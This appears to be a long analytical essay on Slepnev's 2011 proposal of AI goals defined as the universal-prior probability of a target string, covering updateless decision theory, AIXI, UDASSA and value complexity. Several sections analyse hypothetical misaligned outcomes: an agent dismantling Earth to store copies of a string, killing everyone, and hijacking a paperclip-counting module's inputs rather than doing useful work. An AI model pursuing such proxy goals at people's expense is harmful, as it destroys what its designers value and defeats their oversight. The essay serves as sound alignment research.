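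The computational advantage they found in non-negative values also applies here. Estimates of m(A) never fall as more programs halt, and the same is true for any computable, non-negative weights. If the goal includes negative weights or a balance between two strings, a newly discovered program can raise or lower the estimate, so the estimate is no longer even a lower bound.

### A choice that changes a fixed number

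Logical control over m(A) is a special case of a puzzle that Nesov addressed in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). A control problem usually has a variable to set and a formula for how the outcome depends on it. In updateless decision theory, the agent instead controls programs that take no parameters, so their output is completely determined. The output still depends on the agent's choice, but the agent has to discover this dependence by reasoning about where its own algorithm occurs in the program.

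Suppose, for example, that all the programs unrelated to the agent contribute 16/256 to m(A) and 8/256 to m(B). One further program, eight bits long, runs the agent and prints A or B according to the agent's output. This program has probability 2^(−8), or 1/256.

| Agent's output | m(A) | m(B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17/256 | 8/256 | 9/256 |
| B | 16/256 | 9/256 | 7/256 |

An agent that maximises m(A) outputs A, since 17/256 is more than 16/256. An agent that minimises the gap outputs B. The probabilities don't change over time in either case. If the agent outputs A, then m(A) was 17/256 all along, just as the eight-bit program was always going to print A.

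The maximiser could have made its choice without knowing the figure of 16/256, because outputting A adds 1/256 to whatever the other programs contribute. The balancer needs to know what the other programs contribute. If they had contributed 8/256 to m(A) and 16/256 to m(B), it would have had to output A. Needing this information is a serious disadvantage for an agent working with the real universal prior, because no general method can determine which of two strings is more probable.

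Any weighted sum has the maximiser's advantage, provided the agent can tell which programs depend on it. That condition is hard to meet. The designer no longer has to find paperclips in an execution history, but the agent still has to find its own copies, and Slepnev pointed out in a discussion of his earlier work on such agents that nobody tells it where they are. Some copies may run different code that always gives the same output, and no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

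### Deriving what follows from an output

Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) had already described how an agent might do this kind of reasoning. In his setup, both the world and the agent are deterministic programs. The world program runs the agent and returns a utility, and the agent can read the source code of both.

His example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will also take a second box, which holds $1,000. In the world program, the prediction and the choice are two calls to the same agent. The agent searches through formal proofs up to a maximum length for theorems of the form "if I output a, then the utility is u". It soon finds that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000. It can prove this from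 how the world program uses its output, without examining its own code. It then returns the output with the highest utility it has found.

Most of these theorems have a false premise, because the agent returns only one output. But when the agent acts on the best theorem, it makes that theorem's premise true, so the utility stated in the theorem must follow. The same reasoning rules out proofs of absurdly high utilities. If the agent could prove that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars, it would take both, and the world program would have to return a billion. Since the world program cannot do that, a consistent proof system contains no such proof.

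A commenter noted that the argument for this guarantee shows only that the agent gets the utility it expects from the output it chooses. It gives no clear meaning to the claim that a rejected output *would have* led to some other utility.

### Proofs that make themselves true

The rejected outputs cause trouble because, in logic, a statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent outputs B, then "if I output A, then m(A) = 0" is true, and so is the same statement with any other number. Suppose an agent whose goal is to maximise m(A) stops searching as soon as it has one theorem for each output. If it happens to find "if I output A, then m(A) = 0" and "if I output B, then m(A) = 16/256", it outputs B. Its choice makes the first theorem's premise false and both theorems true. The proof system has made no error, but m(A) is 1/256 lower than it would have been if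 the agent had output A.

Such theorems can be provable as well as true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. With an unlucky search order, the misleading pair of theorems meets this condition, because the agent would act on a proof of them and so make them true. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in a note for MIRI, calls this the problem of spurious counterfactuals.

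A long enough search would also turn up the useful theorem, but Slepnev objected that the right length limit can't be worked out from the world program. Five days before the post on the universal prior, he published a different solution, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on an idea he shared with Nesov. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any given program halts. The agent uses it to find out whether a formal system S, such as ordinary arithmetic, can prove a given statement. The agent then follows these steps:

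1. If S proves that the agent does not return some output a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each output a utility that S proves to follow from it.
3. Return the output with the highest utility.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". In the small case above, S can prove that outputting A makes m(A) equal to 17/256. If S could also prove that outputting A makes m(A) equal to 0, it could prove that the agent does not output A. The agent would then immediately output A, making that conclusion false. So if S proves only truths, it cannot prove the spurious theorem. The agent's output is determined, but S cannot prove in advance what it will be, which is enough to keep the alternatives meaningful.

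A commenter suggested the simpler test of rejecting any conditional that is easiest to prove by refuting its premise. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

The oracle solution is awkward for goals about m because the sum in m(A) includes only ordinary programs, and no ordinary program can run an agent that consults a halting oracle. The eight-bit program in the example therefore could not exist for such an agent. The designer would have to either include oracle machines in the sum, which changes the goal, or build an agent that doesn't use the oracle.

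### When there is nothing to prove

The small case also assumed that the agent knows exact values. For the real m(A), it would have to prove the exact value of an uncomputable number. In Slepnev's model, the agent gives up if it finds no provable utility for some output. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) describes a further difficulty, which applies here because the values of m are real numbers. The model works when utilities are whole numbers or fractions, but with real numbers even an oracle may be unable to decide which of two utilities is larger.

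Sometimes the agent can compare its options without knowing the exact value of m(A). Let R be the unknown contribution to m(A) from every program that does not depend on the agent. If only one program depends on the agent, and that program is eight bits long, the agent can prove that outputting A gives R + 1/256 and outputting B gives R. It can compare these without knowing R. But in the real sum, infinitely many programs contain the agent, and it can't examine them all.

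Here Dai's mathematical intuition supplies probabilities instead of proofs. McAllister notes that the theory does not specify how much of the programs' code this intuition can inspect. For a goal about m, the agent needs probabilities for the possible values of m(A) or of the gap.

The balance goal causes more trouble here because a balancer has to consider the whole range of possibilities, whereas a maximiser can safely work with averages. Suppose the balancer thinks the other programs are equally likely to contribute 16/256 to m(A) and 8/256 to m(B), or the reverse. The average is 12/256 for each string, so if the balancer used the averages, it would expect a gap of only 1/256 after either output. But the actual gap will be either 7/256 or 9/256, so the expected gap is 8/256.

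It is also hard to say what makes a mathematical intuition good. Scoring it by how much probability it gives to false statements can fail, as a commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post showed with a counterexample. Suppose a world returns 1000 if the agent outputs 1 and 5 otherwise. An "evil" intuition assigns 99% probability to "if I output 1, the utility is 1" and to "if I output 2, the utility is 5", so the agent outputs 2 and receives 5 instead of 1000. The intuition still gets an excellent score because both statements are true, the first only because the agent doesn't output 1. Another participant, to whom Dai had explained the idea, doubted that anyone could prove such a module works without assuming that it behaves far better than real mathematical intuition does.

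A commenter on the oracle model suggested instead imagining that each copy of the agent has a tiny chance of acting at random. Every output then has some probability, and the agent can consider what usually accompanies it. Slepnev answered that this would work only if the copies deviated together. If they deviate independently, an agent that imagines a different output sees the effect of changing one copy but not all the others. Because the sum for m(A) contains so many copies, the agent would miss most of its influence on m(A).

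### Chaitin's constant and higher oracles

If an agent can influence m(A), it can presumably influence other uncomputable quantities. The reader who responded to Slepnev within the week imagined an agent that controls digits of Ω. Anyone who knew these digits could use them as a halting oracle, to work out which programs halt. Those programs include the agent's own, so Ω depends in part on what the agent does.

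Machines that can consult this oracle have their own halting problem, which takes a stronger oracle to solve. That oracle depends on the weaker one, the next depends on both, and so on up the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies mathematical statements by how many alternations of "for every" and "there exists" they need. Control over Ω therefore seemed to bring control over the entire hierarchy. This confused him, because he had expected the first oracle to shield the higher ones from the agent.

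Nesov replied that an agent controls something only to the extent that the agent's choice of action is influenced by how that thing depends on it. An agent could in principle control a superintelligence that knows everything about the agent, but only if the agent can predict how its possible actions would affect the superintelligence. The agent probably can't do this unless the superintelligence lets it. The original poster said that Christiano's brief reassurance had cleared up most of his confusion.

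Nesov's condition makes the worry much less serious. Suppose the eight-bit program put the agent's output through a long scrambling calculation before printing A or B. The program's result, and so m(A), would still depend on the agent's output, but an agent that could not predict the result of the scrambling would have no reason to prefer one output to the other. Mathematical dependence on an agent is common, but it gives the agent useful control only if the agent knows which output has which effect, and for most statements high in the hierarchy it does not know this.

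### The comparison with AIXI

Slepnev thought that his agent would be as willing as AIXI to kill everyone, but that, unlike AIXI, it probably would not mine its own processor for silicon or become solipsistic.

The difference comes from what each agent sums over. AIXI weighs programs that take its actions as input and return its perceptions and rewards. None of these programs has to contain AIXI. A program may stop sending perceptions, which some authors interpret as death, but no program can change the rule by which AIXI picks its actions. The programs in m(A) receive no input, so the agent can affect the sum only through programs that already run its algorithm or something equivalent. If it destroys the processor in such a program, it loses its later influence over what the program prints, so it has a reason to protect the processor as long as that influence is worth more than the processor's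 silicon.

Slepnev did not explain what he meant by solipsism, but AIXI's goal does refer only to what it perceives. De Blanc compares goals of this kind to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of about the people themselves. m(A) depends on what programs print, and an agent cannot raise it just by feeding itself pleasant inputs.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) support part of this comparison in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, like a video game player who knows that nothing in the game can rewrite them. They also point out that people usually assume, without proof, that a simple repair would fail. This repair, which they call joint AIXI, predicts actions and perceptions as a single sequence from the universal distribution.

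Wyeth and Hutter analyzed joint AIXI in an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the universal distribution never settles on predicting the repetition, even though a person would spot the pattern immediately. These sequences are uncomputable, and the proof lets an adversary choose them. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. If the agent rescales its predictions at each step so they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment that keeps sending perceptions. Wyeth and Hutter expect this result won't extend to random environments, but the question is open.

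This confirms that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world, which was the basis of Slepnev's prediction, but it doesn't show that AIXI would dismantle its processor. The paper explicitly excludes updateless decision theory, so the claim that Slepnev's agent would do better still depends on his argument and on a mathematical intuition that nobody has built.

There are also more promising ways to repair AIXI than there were in 2011. The original AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that if the environment itself contains an AIXI, the true environment lies outside the class that AIXI can consider. An updateless agent with a halting oracle has much the same problem with m(A), since no program in the sum can run the agent. Researchers at MIRI found a way to put AIXI and its environments on the same level by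 giving both access to a "reflective" oracle. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because some reflective oracles can be approximated by a program that keeps revising its answers. The main limitation of the approach is that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who acts on his world from outside, with Emmy, who is part of her world and therefore smaller than it. Emmy can't hold even one complete and accurate model of her world, so she can't reason by listing possible worlds and ruling them out. Slepnev's goal puts a real agent in Emmy's position. The programs that matter most to the agent include simulations of worlds far larger than itself, and it has to predict what they will print without being able to run them.

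## How the goal reaches physical objects

A universal machine fed random bits will sometimes read a program that computes the whole history of our universe. This program counts toward m(A), the probability of the target string A, only if it also prints A and halts. It therefore needs a read-out rule that specifies where in the history to look and how to turn what is there into a string. If the physics takes p bits and the read-out rule takes r bits, the program adds 2^(−(p + r)) to m(A).

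The agent is part of the simulated history, so its choices affect what a read-out rule finds there. Slepnev described this step in one sentence of *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, saying that the AI would notice our world somewhere within the universal prior, notice itself running in that world, and "seize the opportunity for control". How much control it gets and how it uses that control depend on the read-out rules.

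### The price of an address

Specifying where to look takes bits, and in some very simple worlds it takes as many as writing out the thing itself. *A Complete Theory of Everything* (Hutter, 2009) argues that a theory of the whole universe is incomplete until it includes the observer's location. Picking out one of the solar system's eight planets takes only three bits. Hutter's extreme case is the sequence formed by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. A very short program prints this sequence, which contains every finite binary string, including a complete digital record of our universe. But finding that record requires already knowing what it contains, so its address is as long as the record.

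A program that counts through all the binary numbers will eventually print A. To print only A, it must also encode where to stop, which takes about as many bits as A itself. Worlds that contain everything therefore do not dominate m(A).

For one physics program of p bits, let ρ be the chance that random coin flips spell out a read-out rule that prints A from its history. Together, all the read-out rules for that program contribute 2^(−p) × ρ. Summing over the physics programs that contain the agent gives

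m(A) = D + Σ 2^(−p) ρ,

where D is the contribution of all other programs. D includes programs that have A written inside them and simply print it. Their contribution may be far larger than the rest of the sum, but it is constant, so a maximiser can ignore it.

D also includes programs that run the agent with no world around it and print its output. The agent influences what these programs print, but this need not keep it from acting on the physical world. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy, so it can plan to output A when its input is blank and to act on its surroundings when its input is detailed.

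Within the physical worlds, the agent can raise ρ by making A the output of more rules or of shorter ones. A rule's weight halves with each added bit, so one extra 30-bit rule adds as much as 1,024 extra 40-bit rules.

### An illustration with atoms

The numbers in this illustration come from no source, but they show how much the options can differ. Suppose the universe has 10^80 atoms and each atom's position counts as a site. Naming one site takes log2(10^80), or about 266 bits. Suppose also a typical read-out rule has the form "go to site n and print the string that starts there", with every site equally likely. The rest of the instruction takes the same number of bits for every n, so we can leave those bits out.

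| What the agent arranges | Weight |
|---|---|
| One copy of A at an arbitrary site | 2^(−266) |
| Copies at all 10^50 or so sites on Earth | 2^(−100) |
| One copy at a landmark that takes 40 bits to describe | 2^(−40) |
| Copies at a millionth of all sites | 2^(−20) |

The figure for Earth is about 2^(−100) because 10^50 is about 2^166, and 166 − 266 = −100. This assumes that a rule pointing anywhere on Earth finds A. If each copy takes up 1,000 atoms and the rule has to point at a copy's first atom, the weight falls by a factor of about 1,000, to 2^(−110).

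The rule for the landmark copy describes a place instead of numbering it. To match that copy's weight by filling sites, the agent would need about 10^68 atoms, roughly as many as in a hundred billion stars like the Sun.

A rule also has to specify a time. If it picks a moment at random from the universe's first 14 billion years, a copy that lasts one second loses about 59 bits compared with one that lasts throughout, while a copy that lasts a billion years loses about 4. This gives the agent a reason to make its copies durable.

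### Would the agent pave over our world?

Slepnev expected the agent to pave over our world so that it "looks like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible". That prediction is right if most of the weight belongs to rules that pick a viewpoint, take a picture and print it in the format of A. Other kinds of rules would give the agent other incentives.

| What the read-out rule does | What determines A's weight | What the agent would do |
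|---|---|---|
| Takes a picture from a random viewpoint | Share of viewpoints that give exactly A | Make everything look like a paperclip |
| Picks a site at random | Share of sites that hold A | Spread copies through the universe |
| Goes to a landmark | Length of the landmark's description | Put a durable copy at the simplest landmark it can reach |
| Picks one stored record at random | Share of records that contain A | Make copies and erase all other records |
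| Finds the most repeated long pattern | Whether A is that pattern | Build a larger lattice of copies than any rival pattern |

Pictures have a disadvantage because m(A) counts only programs that print exactly A. If A describes a paperclip in 10,000 pixels, a rule that takes pictures prints A only if all 10,000 pixels match. An ordinary paperclip under ordinary light would almost always produce a different string. The agent could control the lighting, but storing A as digital data that a simple rule can read might work better.

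The prior adds up the weights of all these rules, so the agent has to choose between them only where they compete for the same resources. In the atom illustration, paving the Earth is worth 2^(−100). Raising the chance that the landmark copy survives by 2^(−60), or about one in 10^18, is worth the same, because 2^(−40) × 2^(−60) = 2^(−100). The agent would therefore turn the whole Earth into rockets and spare copies for the landmark if this raised that chance by more than 2^(−60).

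Once the agent could do nothing more for the landmark, it would still pave whatever was left, since a gain of 2^(−100) is better than none. Either way it takes the planet apart, so the read-out rules matter less to Slepnev's prediction about the fate of people than to his picture of a world shaped like a paperclip.

The 40 bits are an assumption. Describing the landmark could take thousands of bits, because a program would have to define it in terms of the raw data of the physics. In the illustration, the landmark copy outweighs a paved Earth only if this description takes fewer than 100 bits. The agent might get below that limit by building its own landmark, for instance by storing A at the point where some physical quantity reaches its highest value in the whole history.

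### Is there a short rule that finds the string?

One commenter under Slepnev's post said that a computer memory's wave function looks nothing like the string the memory stores. Another replied that a relatively short program converts one into the other. The first commenter strongly doubted this. He suspected that in many cases it would take more data to say how to find and interpret the memory than to specify both the universe and the memory's content. As evidence, he cited the challenge of reading a computer's memory out of a running Game of Life with a hex editor. The second commenter then explained that the claim about a short program had assumed a universe containing only the memory, and conceded that this assumption was not useful here.

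The concession may have gone too far, because the hex editor test measures how hard it is for a person to discover the right rule, while m(A) depends only on the rule's length. For example, if the memory is a straight row of gliders on a grid with a million cells on each side, and the history lasts a million steps, then specifying the position and time of the first glider takes 60 bits, 20 for each coordinate and 20 for the step. The direction and spacing of the row take a few dozen more, and the program also needs a short test for whether a glider is present. A few hundred bits might be enough to read a row of any length, even if no person could find the row by looking at the screen.

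In our universe the conversion could take many more bits, because the rule has to extract something like a voltage from raw physics. Suppose the shortest direct program for A has 5,000 bits and the physics takes 1,000. With a 1,000-bit read-out rule, the physics and the rule together would add 2^(−2,000) to m(A), far more than the direct program's 2^(−5,000). If the doubter is right and the rule takes 7,000 bits, more than the physics and the content together, they add only 2^(−8,000), and the agent controls only about 2^(−3,000) of m(A).

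A maximiser would act the same way in both cases, but in the second, an agent with the balance goal may have too little influence to close the gap that the direct programs leave between its two strings.

The agent can also choose where and how to write A, so the relevant rule is the shortest one whose result it can change, not the one that reads an ordinary computer. It may do best to arrange matter so that the physics program's raw data contain A at an address that is easy to specify. The agent must know that data format, or at least guess it well, though Slepnev's designer does not need to.

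### UDASSA, a theory of these weights

Several people had already worked on such weights to answer a different question, how an observer should reason about which observer they are when the universe may contain many others like them.

In *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) listed ways to assign probabilities to observer-instants, the momentary states of observers. One option gives each observer-instant the universal-prior probability of the string that describes it. Another gives it the probability of its whole world, but Dai discarded this because simple counting worlds, which contain very many observer-instants, would dominate. He also considered dividing a world's probability by the number of observer-instants in it, but this makes the result more sensitive to what counts as an observer and fails for worlds with infinitely many observer-instants.

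Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer on the same mailing list, described the string version in more detail in July 2005. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) combined the universal distribution (UD) with an "absolute self-selection assumption" (ASSA), under which people should think of their present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. In his *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney suspected that most of an observer's weight comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer for output. These are the same programs that make up the sum of 2^(−p) ρ, with an observer's description in place of A.

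Finney roughly estimated that the selecting part could take less than 1,000 bits, including about 300 to find a brain-sized piece of space. He assumed a universe about the size of the part we can see, with no quantum branching. He thought the description of an observer-moment would take at least gigabytes, so a program that creates a universe and points at the observer would be far shorter than one that writes the description out. The estimate also supports Slepnev's proposal when the target string is very long. For a short description of a paperclip, a program that prints it directly may still be shorter.

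Finney (2005) argued in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that a universe's contribution to an observer-moment's weight depends on the universe's own weight and on the fraction of its resources that the observer-moment uses. Large, slow minds therefore get more weight than small, fast ones. He concluded that if people ever learn to miniaturise or speed up human minds, we should be surprised to find ourselves among those minds unless there are many more of them to compensate. By the same reasoning, Slepnev's agent would gain nothing from storing A on tiny chips that exist for a moment, unless it could make enough of them to fill the same amount of space and time.

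### What happens to copies

Christiano reinvented the theory in April 2011, eight months before Slepnev's post, as Issa Rice recounts on the wiki page *UDASSA*. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano (2011) proposed that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the computation behind it. He added a note that this was exactly Dai's idea. Dai, who had by then abandoned it in favour of updateless decision theory, commented under Christiano's post.

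Copies count in this theory because each one is another place where a program can find the same string. Two simulations of a brain normally get twice the weight of one. Christiano considered a simulation running on a computer two atoms thick, which is then split into two computers, each one atom thick. This doubles the number of copies but makes each harder to specify, and he thought the two effects would cancel in at least some circumstances. Where they cancel, Slepnev's agent would gain nothing by slicing a thick copy of A into thin ones. It would need to use more of the universe, or a part that is easier to find.

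The weights stay finite even in an infinite universe, because programs need longer addresses to reach more distant places. A copy's weight therefore depends on its location. Rice notes that if programs give coordinates from some natural starting point, such as the location of the big bang if that means anything, two people on Earth could have different weights because one is closer to it. A person's weight would even change during a walk. For example, if the coordinates are written in binary, halving all three saves about three bits and multiplies the weight by about eight. Slepnev's agent would then have a reason to move its copies closer to the starting point.

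A commenter on Christiano's post asked whether a program could shorten an address by using a landmark such as a supermassive black hole. If so, copies of A near the right black hole would be worth more than the same number of copies elsewhere.

Encryption makes a copy harder to find. Rice discusses a thought experiment by Andy Drucker about a simulated brain that runs entirely on encrypted data, with the only key in another galaxy. A program can still extract the mind, but it has to locate both the data and the key, which roughly squares the weight. In the atom illustration, the weight would fall from 2^(−266) to 2^(−532), so Slepnev's agent would do better to store A unencrypted. Destroying the key wouldn't erase the mind's weight, because the program simulates the whole history and can read the key from an earlier time.

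When another commenter asked what these probabilities were for, Christiano answered that he could control logical facts to the extent that they depended on his thoughts. He planned to define a probability distribution over observer-moments and then choose whatever would make it as desirable as possible. This is close to Slepnev's proposal, with Christiano as the agent and observer-moments in place of target strings.

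### Finding the right quantum branch

Finney's estimate of under 1,000 bits fails if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. On this view, the world splits at quantum events, and every possible outcome happens in some branch. A short program might compute all the branches, but its read-out rule then has to specify one. Finney, who credits Dai with the objection, concluded that the locating program would become enormous and that a many-worlds universe would seem to contribute almost nothing to an observer's weight.

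A commenter under Christiano's post compared the problem to the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book, so specifying a book's location takes as much information as copying out the book. The comparison is exact for some target strings. If a designer chooses A with 10,000 quantum coin flips, specifying the branch where the flips produced A takes 10,000 bits, as many as writing A down.

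Finney saw two possible solutions and found neither very attractive. The first is that most branches somehow contain the same people. The second is that many worlds is false and a short pseudo-random number generator chooses a single outcome for each quantum event. The program would then need only the generator's short seed, but everything that looks random in our history, including who was born, would have been fixed before the big bang.

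The branch problem is less serious for Slepnev's maximiser than for a theory of observers. A rule can pick a branch at random instead of specifying how every quantum event turned out, and its weight then depends on the share of branches in which the chosen place holds A. If someone builds the agent in a fraction f of all branches, and the agent puts A in the chosen place in a fraction s of those, the rule's weight is multiplied by f × s. The agent cannot change f, which may be extremely small, but f multiplies all its options equally and so does not affect their order. The agent can raise s by choosing a plan that works in as many branches as possible.

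This assumes that read-out rules sample branches in the usual proportions, which is an open question. The Born rule gives the probability of a quantum outcome as the squared size of its part of the wave function. Christiano hoped that the number of ways to specify an observer-moment would follow the same rule, but had not shown that it does. If it doesn't, the agent might prefer a plan that would almost certainly fail under the Born rule but succeeds in branches that are easy to specify.

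### Worlds and claws

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found that UDASSA rests on two assumptions, which he called the "world and claw" assumptions. The first is that the shortest programs for an observer's experience simulate a world and then extract the experience from it, as if with a claw. The second is that these programs have a separate part for each step, so one can hold the world fixed and compare the lengths of the claws.

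Christiano supported the first assumption by arguing that a direct description of a brain would be extremely complex, while the laws of physics are simple. His critics pointed out that a program could instead compress the direct description, or simulate a much smaller world that happens to contain the same thoughts. One of them asked whether all of general relativity and quantum mechanics is implicit in the mind of an ancient thinker like Socrates.

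A related theory in Müller's *Law without law* (2017) provides some indirect support. Müller postulates that a version of algorithmic probability determines what an observer sees next, given only the observer's present state. He doesn't assume an external world, but derives that in the long run observers will seem to live in one with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. That result is about long sequences of experience, so we can infer little from it about which programs print one fixed string such as A.

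Slepnev's maximiser doesn't need the first assumption. Programs that simulate our world must exist, and the agent must be able to influence some of them, but they don't have to be the shortest programs for A. The second assumption matters more for predicting what the agent will do. Carlsmith suggested that a program might save bits by using the same code twice, for example by reading the laws of physics as a set of coordinates. The place with those coordinates would then be exceptionally easy for the program to find, even though it would look ordinary to anyone living there. The agent might value one copy of A at that place more than a whole planet covered in copies elsewhere.

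Carlsmith's main objection is that nobody knows which claws are short. In one of his examples, a million identical people live in numbered rooms, and the claw finds each person by room number. The number 1 has one binary digit and 1,000,000 has twenty, so if each digit adds one bit to the claw's length, the person in the first room gets about half a million times as much weight as the person in the last. Carlsmith found it absurd that a person should expect to be in room 1 because its number is short. A claw that samples at random from all observers, however, would favour nobody. He concluded that applying the theory to real questions is close to guesswork.

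This objection works differently against a goal, because an agent can consistently care half a million times more about a string in room 1 than about the same string in room 1,000,000, however odd that may seem to its designer. But the designer can't predict which rooms the agent will favour. The short claws may also read things that no person would think of as records. Carlsmith wondered why, if short claws have the most weight, he was not a quark or something else that is easier to describe in physical terms than an observer. Slepnev's agent could exploit such claws by encoding A in whatever they read, and the result might look like neither a paperclip nor a computer file.

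The designer can influence which read-out rules are short by choosing the universal machine in the goal's definition. For example, a machine with a built-in instruction for finding paperclips would give much more weight to rules that use that instruction. But the designer would have to write the instruction to work on an arbitrary physics program, which is the same detection problem the proposal was supposed to avoid.

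## Whether a string captures what is valued

Suppose the agent finds every program that contains it, correctly predicts what each will print, and raises m(A) as far as possible. How much this benefits its makers depends on how the string A relates to what they care about, and that relation is looser than it first appears.

### The shape of a paperclip

Slepnev's example is a string A that describes the shape of a paperclip, but the definition of m(A) does not depend on what A describes. One designer could encode a paperclip in one format, another could encode a staple in a different format, and both could end up with the same string by coincidence. They would then have built the same agent, and it would behave the same way for both. It might make metal paperclips, leaving the second designer without staples, or fill disks with copies of A, leaving both without the objects they wanted.

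Storing A on disks seems to raise its probability more than making paperclips does. To print A from a stored copy, a program has to find the copy and read its bits. To print A from a metal paperclip, a program has to find the paperclip, work out where the wire ends and the air begins, correct for the angle at which it lies, measure the bends, round the measurements and write them in the designer's format. Suppose these extra steps take 200 bits. One stored copy then adds as much to A's probability as 2^200, or about 10^60, equally accessible paperclips. A universe of 10^80 atoms, most of them hydrogen, has only enough mass for about 10^56 paperclips of one gram each.

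The agent would make metal paperclips rather than store copies of A only if the read-out rules that measure objects gave it more weight for a given amount of matter than the rules that copy stored bits. This could happen if A were written in the same format as the physics program's raw data, so that the bits at a paperclip's location are A. But the designer would need to know the true physics to know that format, and A would then specify the state of every atom, so a paperclip with one atom out of place would not count.

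In every other case, making metal paperclips helps the agent achieve its goal only slightly, if at all. If the shape of a memory chip made no difference to its cost or capacity, the agent might well shape its chips like paperclips, because a few extra programs would then print A.

### A happy moment, repeated

Slepnev warns of a designer who finds out which computational descriptions of the human brain correspond to happiness and has an agent make those strings more probable. The gap between a description and what it describes is less obvious here. Perhaps a happy brain state is just a pattern of information, and a copy of the pattern is as good as the original.

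UDASSA, the theory that weights an observer-moment by the universal-prior probability of its string, comes close to this view. Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* considers a giant lookup table, a stored list of responses that could stand in for a mind, and finds no reason to disqualify it as an observer-moment, although locating it might take many bits because of its size. On such a view, an agent that covers the Earth with copies of the file is covering it with happiness.

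Many people would say that a file feels nothing. If happiness requires a brain or a computer to undergo some process, a snapshot of one moment is not enough. A longer string could record a whole hour, but it would still leave out what the system would have done had things gone differently. Chalmers raised this objection to Putnam's argument about the rock. The agent also has no reason to run a brain to obtain the string, because the designer has already supplied it and the agent only has to copy it.

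In *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, Slepnev says that such an agent could be better than an unfriendly AI but would still lose many human values. Whether that is right depends partly on whether the copies feel anything. If they do, there would be a vast amount of happiness, though nobody would be leading a life. Otherwise, the outcome would be no better than a planet covered with descriptions of paperclips.

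A designer who lists a thousand different happy moments and has the agent maximise a weighted sum of their probabilities does little to prevent monotony. Suppose that all the copies take up the same space and are equally easy to find, and that a walk by the sea has weight 1 while finishing a proof has weight 0.99. Filling all the space with the walk is worth 1 unit, filling it with the proof is worth 0.99, and dividing it equally between them is worth 0.995. The agent therefore fills all the space with copies of that one walk.

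A designer who wants variety needs a different formula, such as log m(A) + log m(B). An agent maximising this sum would divide its space about equally between copies of A and B if those copies made up most of both probabilities. But suppose that programs outside its control already contribute 2^(−50) to m(A) and 2^(−49) to m(B), and that the agent can add only 2^(−100) in total. Its copies would hardly change either logarithm, and the same increase raises log m(A) more because m(A) is smaller, so the agent would make only copies of A. The designer could instead write one very long string that describes a whole varied life, but the agent would then repeat that life.

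### Why leaving things out is dangerous

Slepnev wrote that "Eliezer's usual arguments apply in full force". He meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who had argued in a series of essays that human values are complex. Evolution left people with many separate desires, and no short formula sums them up. An agent that maximises a formula will give up any amount of what the formula omits for a little more of what it includes, so whatever is omitted tends to be lost entirely.

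Some omissions would also ruin everything else. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. He claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be. Slepnev's happiness maximiser lacks boredom and most other human values.

A hedonist would reject the premise. If happiness is the only thing that is good in itself, then friendship, knowledge and variety matter only because they make people happy, and a world that produces happiness directly loses nothing by lacking them. Yudkowsky answered that he wants scientific discoveries to be real and would not accept a pill that gave him the joy of discovery instead. Someone who would take the pill has little reason to be persuaded by the rest of his argument.

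A better reply is that values are complex, but nobody has to write them out. No programmer could list everything that makes a picture look like a face, yet image models trained on photographs produce convincing faces. A designer could similarly train a model on human judgments and use its scores as the weights in a sum over strings. This considerably weakens the argument, since a goal can then be complex without anyone understanding it in full.

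A trained model helps less with a sum over strings than elsewhere, though. People would train it on strings they can understand and judge, while the agent searches all strings for the one with the highest score per unit of space. If the model badly overrates a single string, the agent will give that string all the space, as it did with the walk by the sea. And even a string with an excellent score is only a description, so the agent can satisfy the goal by writing it down.

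### A module that counts paperclips

The trouble may be that the designer started from a description of the object. People recognize paperclips by perceiving them, so the designer could build a perception module (a camera with software that counts paperclips) and have the goal refer to the module's output.

The module's output does not work as a target string. If A is the message "10^30 paperclips", the agent can raise m(A) by writing that message in places that short rules can specify, without making any paperclips or using the module. To prevent this, the goal has to specify that the string came from the module, so the designer must again locate a physical object in an arbitrary physics program.

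Slepnev discussed a version of this idea with other LessWrong users a few years after his post. He noted that an updateless agent looking for itself in a world program may discover transistors without anyone telling it what a transistor is, but that the designer still has to describe paperclips at the base level of reality.

A commenter proposed defining utility by the output of a paperclip-counting module, with huge penalties for any state in which the module's function has been altered. A stricter version would penalise every state in which the agent cannot prove that the module is intact.

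The first of Slepnev's two objections was that the utility function of an updateless agent has to be a closed mathematical expression, and "what the module perceives" is not one without a mathematical theory of how agents come to have perceptions. UDASSA is one candidate, but any such theory must also specify what happens to the probabilities if, for example, someone copies the module after it wins a lottery. If the chance of winning is one in a thousand and a win leads to a million copies, a theory that gives all copies equal weight makes the module about 99.9% likely to see a win. An agent that cares about what the module sees would then have a strong reason to copy it, regardless of the effect on paperclips.

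His second objection was that he would not build the agent even with the right theory, because it might hijack the module's inputs instead of doing useful work. The proposed penalties cover changes to the module itself, so they would not apply if the agent pointed an intact module at a screen showing paperclips. The designer could add a penalty for misleading inputs, but deciding which inputs are misleading requires knowing how many paperclips there really are.

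### The search for UDT-AIXI
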